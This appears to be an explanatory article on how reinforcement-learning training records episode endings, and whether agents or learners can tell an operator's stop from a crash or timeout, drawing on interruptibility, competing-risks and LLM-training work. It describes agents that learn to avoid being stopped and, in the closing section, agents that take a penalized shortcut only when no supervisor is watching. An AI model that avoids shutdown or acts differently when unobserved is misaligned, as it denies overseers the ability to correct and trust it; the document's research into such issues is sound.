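# Whether learning agents can tell a human override from an ordinary end of an episode

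## How episodes end and who can know why

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act in a task and scoring the results. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each episode, the agent runs from a starting state to an ending, then the task resets and the agent tries again. Many endings are part of the task, such as when a player wins the game or a robot breaks. Sometimes a person stops the agent instead. AI safety researchers have worried for about a decade that an agent stopped this way often enough during training could learn to avoid these stops or cause them. How serious this worry is depends partly on whether the agent, or the procedure that trains it, can tell a stop by a person from any other ending.

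### One robot, four endings

A delivery robot carries a parcel down a corridor to a door, moving once per time step. In four separate runs it comes to a halt at step 60:

- It reaches the door and hands over the parcel.
- It falls down a flight of stairs and breaks.
- It is ten steps short of the door when the clock runs out, because the training program capped this run at 60 steps.
- It is ten steps short of the door, with plenty of time left, when an operator presses stop. The operator has seen a forklift in a side passage that the robot's camera does not cover.

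The arrival and the fall are environmental terminations, meaning the task itself ended the episode and no more reward is available. The expired clock is a timeout, which is one kind of truncation. A truncation comes from outside the task and stops an agent that could have earned more reward. The operator's press is an override, meaning a stop or takeover by a person (or by a system acting for one) that the task's rules did not require. This override is also a truncation, whatever the training code calls it, because the robot could still have delivered the parcel.

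The last event in an episode may not explain why the agent failed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, including one where the agent walks towards a goal that is worth 50 points and ends the episode. A cell on the way has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent. An interrupted agent stays stuck there, losing a point per step, until the 100-step limit that applies to every episode. A log that kept only the final event would show a timeout, although the override came much earlier and was the reason the agent never reached the goal.

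### State, reward, policy, learner

The state is the full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, how much charge it has, where the forklift is, what the operator is about to do. An observation is whatever part of that reaches the agent, such as a camera image. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Suppose the robot gets 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for everything else. The discounted return adds up the rewards from now on, and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

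$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a delivery 60 steps away counts for 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and a delivery ten steps away for about 0.90. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there, given how it behaves. If the robot reliably finishes the trip, the value of its state in the corridor is about 0.90 both when the clock runs out and when the operator presses stop, while the value after the fall is zero.

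Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. When γ is 0.99, the agent in effect plans for about 100 steps. This assumed ending has no specified cause and is equally likely everywhere. A hazard is the probability that the episode ends at this step from a given cause, if it has not ended before. Near the stairs, the robot has a high hazard of falling, and near forklifts it may have a high hazard of an operator stopping it. A fixed γ can't represent either hazard.

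People often use "agent" for both the policy and the learner. The policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed. The learner is the training procedure that changes the policy using recorded experience, typically on a slower timescale than the acting. The learner's records can hold information that never reaches the policy. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained simulated robots under a supervisor who could intervene only with an emergency stop. Each stored step contained the state, the action, the next state and a reward of −1 if the supervisor had hit the stop, otherwise 0. The learner therefore had a record of every stop, but the policy's only input was the current state, which did not indicate whether a stop had occurred.

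### What the policy cannot see

Most tasks are partially observable, meaning that the agent's observations give it incomplete information about the state. The formal model of such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applies techniques from operations research to choosing actions in these processes. Murphy gives the example of a robot whose camera shows a door in a maze where many doors look the same but require different moves.

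An agent that ignores the problem can fail to reach its goal. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. Two stretches of hallway look alike but require different actions. Any fixed rule that chooses an action from the current view alone always gets one of the two wrong, and the average number of steps to the printer is infinite.

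An operator's intention is this kind of hidden state. Suppose the robot is at the same spot in the corridor in two cases, with the same camera image and the same history. In one, the operator has decided to press stop at the next step. In the other, the operator is looking at a phone. This difference will decide whether the parcel arrives, but the robot has observed nothing that distinguishes the two cases, so any policy must give both the same action or the same probabilities over actions. A more capable policy would not help, because the information is missing from its input.

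The situation improves when the operator's decision depends on what the agent has been doing. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled an observer, for instance a passenger in a self-driving car, who assigns a cost to each thing the agent does and keeps a running total C. The agent never sees these costs. At each step the observer ends the episode with probability

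$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C - b)}}$$

where b is a constant that sets how patient the observer is. Take b = 4 for illustration. With no accumulated cost the hazard is about 2% per step, and once C reaches 4 it is 50%. Two cars at the same junction with the same view ahead can therefore face very different chances of a stop, depending on how they drove over the last few minutes. Here memory within the episode helps. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that if the costs are known, the current state and the running total together are enough to act optimally, and the rest of the history adds nothing.

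### Who knows, and when

Whether "the agent" can tell an override from an ordinary ending is several questions. Here, saying that something knows the cause of an ending means only that the cause is in the data it works from or can be inferred from those data.

A designer may know why an episode ended when the learning agent does not. For example, the operator's console may record the stop with a time stamp while the training code receives only a signal that the episode is over. Standard tools make it easy to leave out the cause by accident. Gymnasium, an open-source library that connects agents to simulated tasks, reports two kinds of ending. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, define termination as depending on the state reached and truncation as depending on time. Neither signal is reserved for a person's decision to stop the run, so a designer who wants the learner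 to have that information must supply a cause label, a record of what ended the episode.

An agent may also learn the cause while it is acting. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), each agent receives a signal, PUSHED or RELEASED, at every step before it chooses an action. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe an agent that registers a button press but sees no effect, because its observations then come from a simulation in which the task continues undisturbed. A designer can evidently give an agent correct information about the press while misleading it about what the press did to the real robot.

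The other way to divide the question is by time. Anticipation is predicting an override before it happens, detection is noticing it as it happens, and attribution is working out afterwards that it caused the episode to end. The delivery robot anticipates a stop if it has grounds to expect one near side passages. It detects the stop if a signal from the button arrives while it can still compute. Much theoretical work assumes detection. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models an agent that acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again, ideally by shutting itself down. This requires at least one observation and one action after the press. If the button cuts the power, the policy gets neither and cannot detect the override.

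Working out why an episode ended is even harder for a policy, because agents typically reset their internal state when a new episode begins. Once the operator presses stop, the policy can't look back on that episode, and it starts the next one with no memory of it. At most, it can anticipate the override or detect it. The policy's parameters do persist, and the learner updates them. The cause must therefore be worked out by the learner, or by an agent with lasting memory, such as one that can read the logs of its own earlier runs.

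A policy can still benefit from the learner's attribution. After training on many stopped runs, the policy may slow down at every side passage, in effect anticipating a stop, without any representation of an operator or a button.

The work of Tennenholtz and colleagues shows this division of labour clearly. Their learner estimates the observer's hidden costs from many episodes, using both the steps at which somebody intervened and those at which nobody did, since both carry information about the hazard. The policy then receives the running total of estimated cost as an extra input. In their model only the observer can cut an episode short, so the learner has to work out which behaviour provoked the ending but not who ended the episode. A robot that can also fall down the stairs would first have to work out whether a person ended the episode.

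### Interruptions and final stops

The argument about memory assumed that the override ends the episode, but many overrides don't. In an interruption, as the term is used here, someone or something overrides the agent by forcing it to take certain actions for a while, and then the agent resumes. If the agent keeps any memory within the episode, it can look back after resuming, so it may be able to attribute the override as well as detect it.

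The same difference matters to engineers who design controls. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) contrasts an emergency stop, which requires a restart, with an intervention button, which briefly suspends the automation and lets it resume after a preset time. People tend to avoid the emergency stop and let a doubtful process continue, because restarting is slow and expensive. If that also holds during training, a learner whose operators rely on an emergency stop would see fewer final stops than their objections would justify.

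Some of the best-known theorems cover only temporary interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) define an interruption as a policy temporarily imposed on the agent, for example one that walks it away from a cliff edge. They prove that certain learning algorithms, even when interrupted repeatedly, still learn to behave as if they would never be interrupted again. Their results for standard algorithms assume that every state of the task can be reached from every other. A robot switched off for good cannot leave that state, which breaks the assumption. Counting the reset to a new episode as another move would restore the assumption, but it would also make the stop part of the task, and the aim was to keep it out. The stuck agent in Leike and colleagues' test world is an awkward intermediate case, since the episode continues but the agent never resumes its own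 course.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night or one announced in advance. The agent knows these are coming, and designers want it to prepare, for example by finding a sensible place to put down a parcel it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

Policy documents use these terms more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and it recommends graded controls, from throttling to full termination. A theorem about resumable interruptions applies at most to the milder of these controls.

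### Why the cause matters for incentives

The learner pushes the policy towards whatever its records associate with a higher return, so the way a stop is recorded can change what the agent becomes inclined to do about stops. If the operator halts the robot ten steps from the door, the policy is trained differently depending on whether the future after the halt is recorded as worth nothing or 0.90. Soares and colleagues ask that an agent have no incentive to prevent or cause the press of its shutdown button, and either incentive could in principle arise from how stops are recorded. Pronovost and colleagues report a case in which one did, although the reward included no penalty for being stopped. It also matters which part of the system has information about why an episode ended. The learner can use this information to correct for the cause, but if the policy has it too, the policy can act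 on it and might prepare for a stop it expects or try to avoid it.

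## How training treats a finished episode and one that was cut short

One line of training code determines whether the future after a halt counts as zero or as 0.90. It computes the number that the learner moves its value estimate towards after each step, and it should treat a finished episode differently from one that was interrupted or timed out.

### The two update targets

An environmental termination leaves the agent in a terminal state, which has a value of zero. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, distinguishes termination from truncation using the Markov decision process, the formal description of a task's states, actions, transitions and rewards. That description includes terminal states but not truncation conditions. After a truncation, the process still has a next state, although the agent never reaches it.

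A learner could wait for the end of each episode and add up the rewards, but many algorithms update after every step. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The learner fills in the rest of the return with its current value estimate for s′, a step known as bootstrapping. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting target y as

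$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at an environmental termination} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

The learner then moves its estimate for s a little towards y. When the operator stops the delivery robot, r is 0, so the first line gives a target of 0 and the second gives about 0.90.

### What a wrong label costs

Take an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step of an endless task, with γ = 0.9. Its value v has to satisfy v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10. Now suppose that something outside the task cuts the run at random, with a 10% chance at every step, and that the learner records each cut as a termination. Nine times in ten the target is 1 + 0.9v, and one time in ten it is only 1. The estimate settles at the average:

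$$v = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,v = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.3$$

The estimated value has nearly halved, although the task and the agent's behaviour have not changed. If the learner had recorded the cuts as truncations, every target would have been 1 + 0.9v, and the value would have stayed at 10 however often episodes were cut short.

In this formula, 0.81 replaces the discount factor γ. In general, if each step has a probability h of a mislabelled cut, γ becomes γ(1 − h). This fits Murphy's interpretation of the discount factor as an assumed chance of ending, because the learner in effect adds the mislabelled cuts to the chance of ending already built into γ.

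A lower discount factor changes the agent's choices as well as its value estimates. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 3 in five steps or a reward of 10 in fifteen. With a discount factor of 0.9, the small reward is worth 1.8 now and the large one 2.1, so the agent should wait for the large one. With 0.81, the figures are 1.0 and 0.4, so the agent should take the small one. This assumes that cuts are equally likely everywhere. If they are more common in certain states and rewards are positive, the learner lowers its value estimates for those states more than for the rest.

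### Time limits that belong to the task and time limits that don't

A timeout can be a real ending rather than a truncation. If the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, the limit is part of the task, so no reward exists beyond it and a target of r is correct. Pardo and colleagues argue that the policy then needs the remaining time as an input, since the same position is worth more with 200 steps to go than with two. They call an agent with this input time-aware. Other tasks have no natural limit, and the designer resets the agent every few hundred steps only to give it varied experience. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues keep bootstrapping at the cut, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

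When an agent can't observe the clock, timeouts appear random, and their apparent probability in a given state depends on what the agent does. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps. If the agent always stays in its starting state, one in every 100 steps there ends the episode, so each step seems to carry a 1% chance of ending it. If the agent always moves away from that state, no episode ends there and the chance seems to be zero, even though the time limit is the same.

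This dependence on behaviour causes trouble during training because behaviour keeps changing. Many learners reuse stored experience, and the stored endings reflect hazards that the current policy no longer produces. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a 200-step limit. A larger store of experience made the learner perform much worse when it treated timeouts as terminations, but the size of the store hardly mattered when it bootstrapped at timeouts. They also found that standard agents on some simulated walking tasks kept up with time-aware agents at first and then levelled off. As the walkers improved, they reached the time limit more often and so got inconsistent returns from states that looked alike.

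A second grid shows how far the handling of timeouts can change what an agent learns. One corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20. Each move costs a point, staying put costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with the same algorithm, starting each episode from a random cell:

| Agent | Sees time left | Timeout treated as | What it learned |
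|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Termination | Head for the closest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| Time-aware | Yes | Termination | Head for the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | No | Truncation | Head for the most rewarding goal |

The time-aware policy is the best one for a game that really lasts three steps, and the bootstrapping policy is the best one if the limit exists only during training. The standard agent learned neither, because of the same arithmetic as in the example above. It gives a cell next to the 50-point corner a value of 49. One cell further away, correct bootstrapping gives −1 + 0.99 × 49, or 47.5. The standard agent gets that target only two times in three, because a third of its moves from there are the last of the episode and get a target of −1, so its estimate is 31.3. Four steps from the corner,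 its value for heading there is about 12, compared with about 45 under bootstrapping. A cell next to the 20-point corner has a value of 19, so the standard agent goes to that corner instead.

A policy that is given the remaining time also behaves differently as the end approaches. In another of their tasks, a car must reach an exit nine places ahead and can either wait in a queue or overtake, with a 10% risk of crashing each time it overtakes. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a time-aware agent with 300 steps learned to leap forward just before the limit because nothing after it counted, even though it would then have fallen over. By contrast, a Hopper agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

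Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, confirmed the benefit of bootstrapping at time limits with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. It helped most on two simulated walkers, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than the others. They note that researchers often overlook this detail or don't document it.

### Two signals in place of one

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported every ending with a single signal called `done`. Learning code commonly computed its target as r + γ(1 − done)v̂(s′), which drops the estimated value of future rewards at every ending, including timeouts. A separate field recorded whether the time limit had caused the ending, but the Farama Foundation found that a large number of implementations ignored it. In July 2022, its developers checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a widely taught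 learning algorithm, and found that only one handled timeouts correctly.

Since version 0.26, the library has returned two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the corrected target as r + γ(1 − terminated)v̂(s′). The developers had considered putting the extra information in `done`, but old code would have kept running without using it, so they chose a change that forces programmers to rewrite the line that reads these signals. A time limit that is part of the task still counts as a termination, and for such tasks the library can add the current time step to the agent's observation.

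Besides the right label, the learner needs the right continuation value. Training code often stores episodes end to end, so the state recorded after a truncated step may be the first state of the next episode. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library for these calculations, therefore requires the calling program to supply the value of the state where the run stopped. When the delivery robot is halted after 60 steps, ten steps from the door, a learner that read the next stored value instead would use the value of a fresh start 70 steps from the door. That value is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49, while the correct one is about 0.90.

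### Where a person's stop fits

Gymnasium's standard wrapper for truncating episodes counts steps. Towers and colleagues describe truncation in terms of time, so by their description an operator's stop is neither a termination nor a truncation. The library's reference page, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, defines truncation more broadly, as any ending condition outside the Markov decision process. It gives the example of a robot physically going out of bounds, and allows the signal to end an episode before a terminal state. Pardo and colleagues would bootstrap after any early ending that the environment did not cause. Under either broader definition, a designer should mark the operator's stop as a truncation, and the learner should use the target of about 0.90.

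The choice of signal also affects how the agent behaves before the ending. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line on a course that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. By the same logic, a robot whose stops count as truncations should learn to approach a likely stop as if the trip would continue.

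If an operator's stop is marked as a truncation, the learner still cannot tell it from a time limit. A designer could add a label for the cause to `info`, the dictionary that Gymnasium returns with each step. However, the old record of timeouts was in the same dictionary, and most programmers overlooked it.

Bootstrapping is also less reliable after a human stop than after an ordinary timeout. A timeout occurs regardless of what is about to happen, but an operator may press stop because something is about to go wrong. Suppose a forklift is approaching in one in five of the runs that reach a certain spot in the corridor, and the operator stops the robot every time. The robot completes the other four in five, so the learner estimates the spot's value at 0.90 from those runs and uses the same figure for the stopped ones. Without the operator, a fifth of the runs would end in a collision and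 the true value would be 0.72, which is also the estimate the learner would reach if the stops were recorded as terminations.

That agreement holds only if every stop prevented a crash. If the operator had stopped the robot for no good reason, 0.90 would have been right for the stopped runs. The termination label also lowers the value of being stopped, whatever the reason, so the robot may learn to avoid the operator as well as the forklift. Safe interruptibility rules out that outcome. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. These are hard to get for situations where somebody always intervenes.

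A scheduled nightly stop that the robot should plan for is part of the task, much like a built-in time limit. Gymnasium's convention would therefore treat it as a termination, provided the robot can observe the time.

### Answers that run out of room

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on a large scale, and the most common cause of truncation in this training is a length limit. The model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one answer is usually one episode. The episode finishes when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer. A program then checks the answer and assigns the reward. If the model reaches the maximum length first, the training system cuts the answer off, usually before the model has stated a result.

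A cut-off answer has no final result for the checker to credit, so by default it gets the same reward as a wrong one. *PAEC* (2026) trained models with a limit of 3,072 tokens and notes that this creates a selection pressure against long answers. About a tenth of answers hit the limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted.

The textbook remedy is often unavailable, because a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no value estimate to bootstrap from. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

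$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The learner makes an answer with a positive score more likely and one with a negative score less likely.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off answers out of the update because a penalty may punish sound reasoning merely for its length. Adding this filtering to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 30% to 36% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Further changes were then added one at a time. A looser limit on how quickly the learner can raise a token's probability brought the score to 38%, a gradual length penalty to 41%, equal weighting of tokens across long and short answers to 42%, and a filter that drops questions with all-right or all-wrong answers to 50%. The changes were added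 in only one order, so the figures don't measure how much overlong filtering would add to the finished recipe.

The gradual length penalty makes the limit part of the task. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens incur no penalty. The penalty then grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. A language model can in principle infer how many tokens it has left, because its input includes its answer so far. Pardo and colleagues observe that elapsed time is enough for time-awareness if the limit is fixed.

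Later results on filtering are mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) tested DAPO's two methods for handling overlong answers, filtering and a gradual penalty, on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model and found neither effective. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because running over the limit was no longer penalized, while the gradual penalty produced the shortest and limited performance. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with models trained to write code, whose performance rose quickly and then fell when every cut-off answer was left out of training.

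Li and colleagues therefore exclude only some of the cut-off answers, chosen at random from those that aren't already known to be wrong and don't end in repeated text. This gave steadier training and better final performance than excluding all cut-off answers or none. An answer that is looping when it hits the limit has arguably failed already, so it makes sense to keep its low reward. In effect, they use an answer's content to guess what would have happened without the cut.

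A run left out of the update can still influence it. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) trains research agents that can run out of either tokens or turns, a turn being one exchange with a tool. It excludes such runs from the update but keeps their rewards in the group average. Suppose a group has one right answer with a reward of 1, one wrong answer with a reward of 0, and two cut-off runs that also count as 0. The right and wrong answers would score +1 and −1 if the cut-off runs were left out of the average, but including them changes the scores to about +1.7 and −0.6, so the learner reinforces the right answer more and discourages the wrong one less.

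Methods that train a value estimate can bootstrap. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance, cuts answers after 8,000 tokens to save computing time, learns from the unfinished part, and lets the model continue in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens in total. At the cut, it assumes that one more token would leave the value unchanged. With no reward at that step and a discount factor of 1, the last token then gets neither credit nor blame. Recording the cut as a failure would have penalized an answer with an estimated 60% chance of success by 0.6 at that point. The method scored 62% on AIME 2024 and took 60% less time than a comparable method that waited for complete answers, though the score can't be credited to the handling of cuts alone.

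*T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses different rules for success, failure and truncation. It trains language-model agents on simulated household and shopping tasks and rewards each step for reducing the predicted number of turns to success. After a success, that number is set to zero. A failed ending earns no step reward, because setting the number to zero there too would credit an agent that gave up eight turns from success with eight turns of progress. At a truncation, the version with a value estimate uses the state actually reached, and the GRPO version gives no step reward for the last turn.

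When a training system stops a run on purpose, what the learner should do with the run depends on why it was stopped. *Selective Rollout* (2026) compares several attempts at the same task partway through and stops them all if they are too alike to teach the learner much. The system logs a reward for the stopped runs but drops them from the update, because that reward is "not a real outcome". ESPO, from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), stops an answer when signs of failure pass a threshold and records it as a failure, with an explicit reward at the stopping point. Some of those answers would have succeeded, a risk the paper puts at 2.7%. A person may likewise stop a run because it is going wrong, or for an unrelated reason such as the end of a shift, and a single `truncated` signal covers both cases.

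## What an agent can infer about why an episode ended

Training code may record an operator's stop and a crash with the same signal, but the learner could still work out which one happened. Suppose the delivery robot's log ends at step 60 with no cause label, either because the robot fell down the stairs or because an operator pressed stop. The learner has the history up to that step and thousands of earlier runs. Whether it can identify the cause from these depends on how often each cause ends a run in that situation, and on whether anything else in the data differs between the two.

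### The odds at the moment of the ending

Write h_o for the override hazard at this step and h_c for the crash hazard, and assume that at most one of them can end the run at any given step. If the run has ended here, the probability that a person ended it is the override hazard divided by the sum of the hazards:

$$P(\text{override} \mid \text{ended now}) = \frac{h_o}{h_o + h_c}$$

Each additional cause adds its own hazard to the denominator. Towell (2026), in *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems*, proves the continuous-time version for machines that fail as soon as any part fails, assuming that the parts fail independently. The formula above doesn't need that assumption, because each hazard is defined as the chance that the episode ends from that cause at that step.

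With an override hazard of 0.02 and a crash hazard of 0.03, the probability that an override ended the episode is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. The relevant hazards are those in the robot's situation at the time, not their averages over the whole task. Near a side passage full of forklifts, the hazards might be 0.04 for an override and 0.001 for a fall, which makes an override 98% likely. At the top of the stairs the figures might be reversed, making an override only 2% likely.

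A cue can shift these odds. Suppose the robot's last camera frame shows the operator reaching for the console before 40% of overrides but before only 5% of crashes, so the cue is eight times likelier before an override. If q_o and q_c are these two probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{override} \mid \text{ended now, cue}) = \frac{h_o\, q_o}{h_o\, q_o + h_c\, q_c}$$

Seeing the cue in the last frame raises the probability of an override from 40% to about 84% (odds of 2:3 to 16:3), and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 30%. *Inference based on the EM algorithm for the competing risks model* (Craiu and Duchesne, 2004) uses the same update for machine failures, where the cue is an inspector's incomplete diagnosis.

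The same cue is much less useful for identifying an override when overrides are rare. If the override hazard is 0.001 and the crash hazard is still 0.03, the cue raises the probability that an override ended the episode from 3% to only 21%.

### When the data cannot settle the split

These calculations treat the hazards as known, but a learner has to estimate them from past runs. Suppose its log contains no cause labels and no cues, and both hazards are the same at every step. The probability that a run ends at exactly step t is then

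$$(1 - h)^{t-1}\, h, \qquad \text{where } h = h_o + h_c$$

This expression contains only the total. If the total is 0.05, then 3.2% of runs end at step 10, whether the split is 0.02 and 0.03, 0.05 and 0, or 0 and 0.05. A million more runs would give a very precise estimate of the total, but every split would still fit the data equally well, so the learner could never arrive at the figure of 40%.

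Statisticians have long faced this problem in the study of competing risks, where a patient or a machine can fail from any of several causes and researchers see only the first failure. Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin, in *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures*, call a cause masked when the immediate examination doesn't reach a definite diagnosis. Towell calls two causes "diagnostically confounded" if every diagnosis that includes one also includes the other, and proves that the data then determine only the sum of their hazards. Using the same "episode over" signal for overrides and crashes confounds them in this way.

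Labels on some of the endings help, but less than one might expect. Suppose a log of 100 endings attributes 20 to overrides and 30 to crashes, and leaves 50 blank. If labels go missing equally often for both causes, overrides caused 40% of the endings. That share rises to 70% if all the blanks are overrides and falls to 20% if none are. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, describes a common assumption that the chance of a missing label depends on neither the true cause nor the time of failure, which rules out these extremes. Towell needs a similar condition and considers it the one most likely to fail in practice. It looks doubtful for the robot too, because a crash sensor may log nearly every fall while a stop button that cuts the power may leave no entry.

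Narrowing down a cause is also useful. Towell gives an example of six machines with three parts each. Four machines fail, and the diagnosis identifies the exact part in one case and leaves two candidates in each of the other three. The best estimate of the total failure rate is four failures divided by 18.7 units of running time, or 0.214. The incomplete diagnoses affect only how the estimate divides this total among the parts, which here is 0.137 for one part and 0.0385 for each of the other two.

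A learner can also settle on an arbitrary split between causes without any sign that something is wrong. Craiu and Duchesne consider data in which some failures have a known cause, nobody follows up the failures whose cause is masked, and the ratio of the hazards stays constant over time. If the chance of masking may differ between causes, many answers fit the data equally well. Their estimation algorithm still converges, but the answer it reaches depends on where it started. Running it from several starting points exposes the problem. When the ratio of the hazards changes over time, these answers no longer fit equally well, but the algorithm may need thousands of iterations, while in their simulations it typically needed fewer than 20.

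The most dependable remedy is to find out the true cause in a sample of cases. Flehinger and colleagues combine initial diagnoses with definitive ones, such as autopsies, for a small number of masked failures. For the robot, somebody could check a random sample of 50 unlabelled endings against the operator's console. If 20 are overrides, the estimated share among unlabelled endings is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Craiu and Duchesne allow the choice of cases to depend on what the log already contains, such as the time of failure, but not on the unknown cause itself. Checking only the endings that an operator remembers would break that condition.

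Without such checks, the analyst can, according to Towell, merge the confounded causes into one, assume that they have equal hazards, or use prior beliefs about each. A training system with a single ending signal already merges them. In the robot's case, assuming equal hazards would put both at 0.025. If the analyst used a prior instead, the split would depend entirely on that prior until better diagnoses came in.

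Even when the cause of every ending is labeled, the learner can't estimate how the causes depend on each other. It can estimate the hazard of each cause, which *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (2018) describes as the basic quantity that such data identify. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) traces the problem of estimating dependence back to work in the 1950s and 1970s and notes that one statistician called it an "identifiability crisis".

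If two warehouses have the same override and crash hazards, the robot's logs will be the same in both, including the labels, even if every run the operator stops in one warehouse would have crashed a moment later and none would have in the other. The learner can therefore infer from the label that a person ended the run, but not whether the robot would otherwise have delivered the parcel. It lacked the same information in the forklift example, where it had to choose between a continuation value of 0.90 and one of zero.

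### What breaks the tie

To separate overrides from crashes without labels, the learner needs something that affects one hazard and leaves the other alone. There are several candidates:

- Fixed timing. If operators halt all robots at 2 a.m., the log shows a burst of endings at that hour which falls can't explain. The learner needs the clock time in its records, since without it these endings look like chance, as timeouts do.
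- Particular states. Suppose the total hazard is 0.03 in an empty corridor and 0.05 beside side passages, and the floor is equally safe in both places. Something at the passages then accounts for the extra 0.02.
- Visible supervisors. If the total hazard is 0.05 with an operator in view and 0.03 without one, the difference is an estimate of the override hazard. It is a bad estimate if operators come to watch mainly when the floor is wet.
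- Reaction delay. A fall ends the run almost as soon as the robot loses its footing, but a person has to notice a problem and then press the button. If the robot takes ten steps a second and an operator needs about a second, overrides should cluster about ten steps after whatever provoked them.
- Changes in behaviour. Suppose the robot slows down, which cuts its falls to a third and has no effect on operators. If the total hazard drops from 0.05 to 0.03, then two thirds of the crash hazard equals 0.02, so the crash hazard was 0.03 and the override hazard is 0.02.

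The operators' behaviour can shift as well. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) showed 160 people short summaries of how a simulated car drove, then asked them in which of two paused scenes they would take over. The car drove badly only in the leftmost lane. People shown summaries that scored higher on predicting the car's actions were better at picking the scenes where it was about to make a poor move. The study measured answers to questions rather than real takeovers, but it suggests that a briefing can change the override hazard even when the car drives the same way. A learner with data from before and after the briefing could use that change to help distinguish overrides from ordinary endings.

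Each item on the list depends on an assumption that the learner can't check from the log. The calculation for the slower robot fails if operators relax when it slows down. The learner may also be able to separate two causes without knowing which one is human. The extra endings at side passages could come from operators pressing stop or from forklifts hitting the robot. To call them overrides, the learner needs outside knowledge, for example that the passages have barriers.

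Constant hazards, as in the example with a total of 0.05, are an unfavourable case because they have the same shape over time, so only the diagnoses can separate them. Towell shows that hazards with different shapes over time are easier to separate, provided that the diagnoses distinguish the causes at least some of the time.

### Visible supervisors and hidden endings

If the policy can see the supervisor, it can use this information while the episode is still running. Leike and colleagues built a test world to study this. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shortcut across a marked cell. Each episode starts with a 50% chance that a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe whether one is. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the marked cell, but only if the supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long path every time.

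Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. An agent that couldn't see the supervisor would lose 15 points on average by crossing the cell. Each step loses one point, so that agent would take the long path unless the detour added more than 15 steps. The agent in this world therefore misbehaves because it can tell when somebody is watching. The same concern arises with language models that can recognize an evaluation.

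The supervisor in this world punishes the agent but never stops it, so the experiment is not direct evidence about overrides. The same reasoning still applies to them. If the robot can see whether an operator is at the console, that observation helps the learner separate the hazard of an override from the hazard of an ordinary end, and it lets the policy behave differently when no operator is there. Leike and colleagues suggest penalizing any statistical dependence between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, or inspecting at random so that the agent always has reason to act as if someone were watching.

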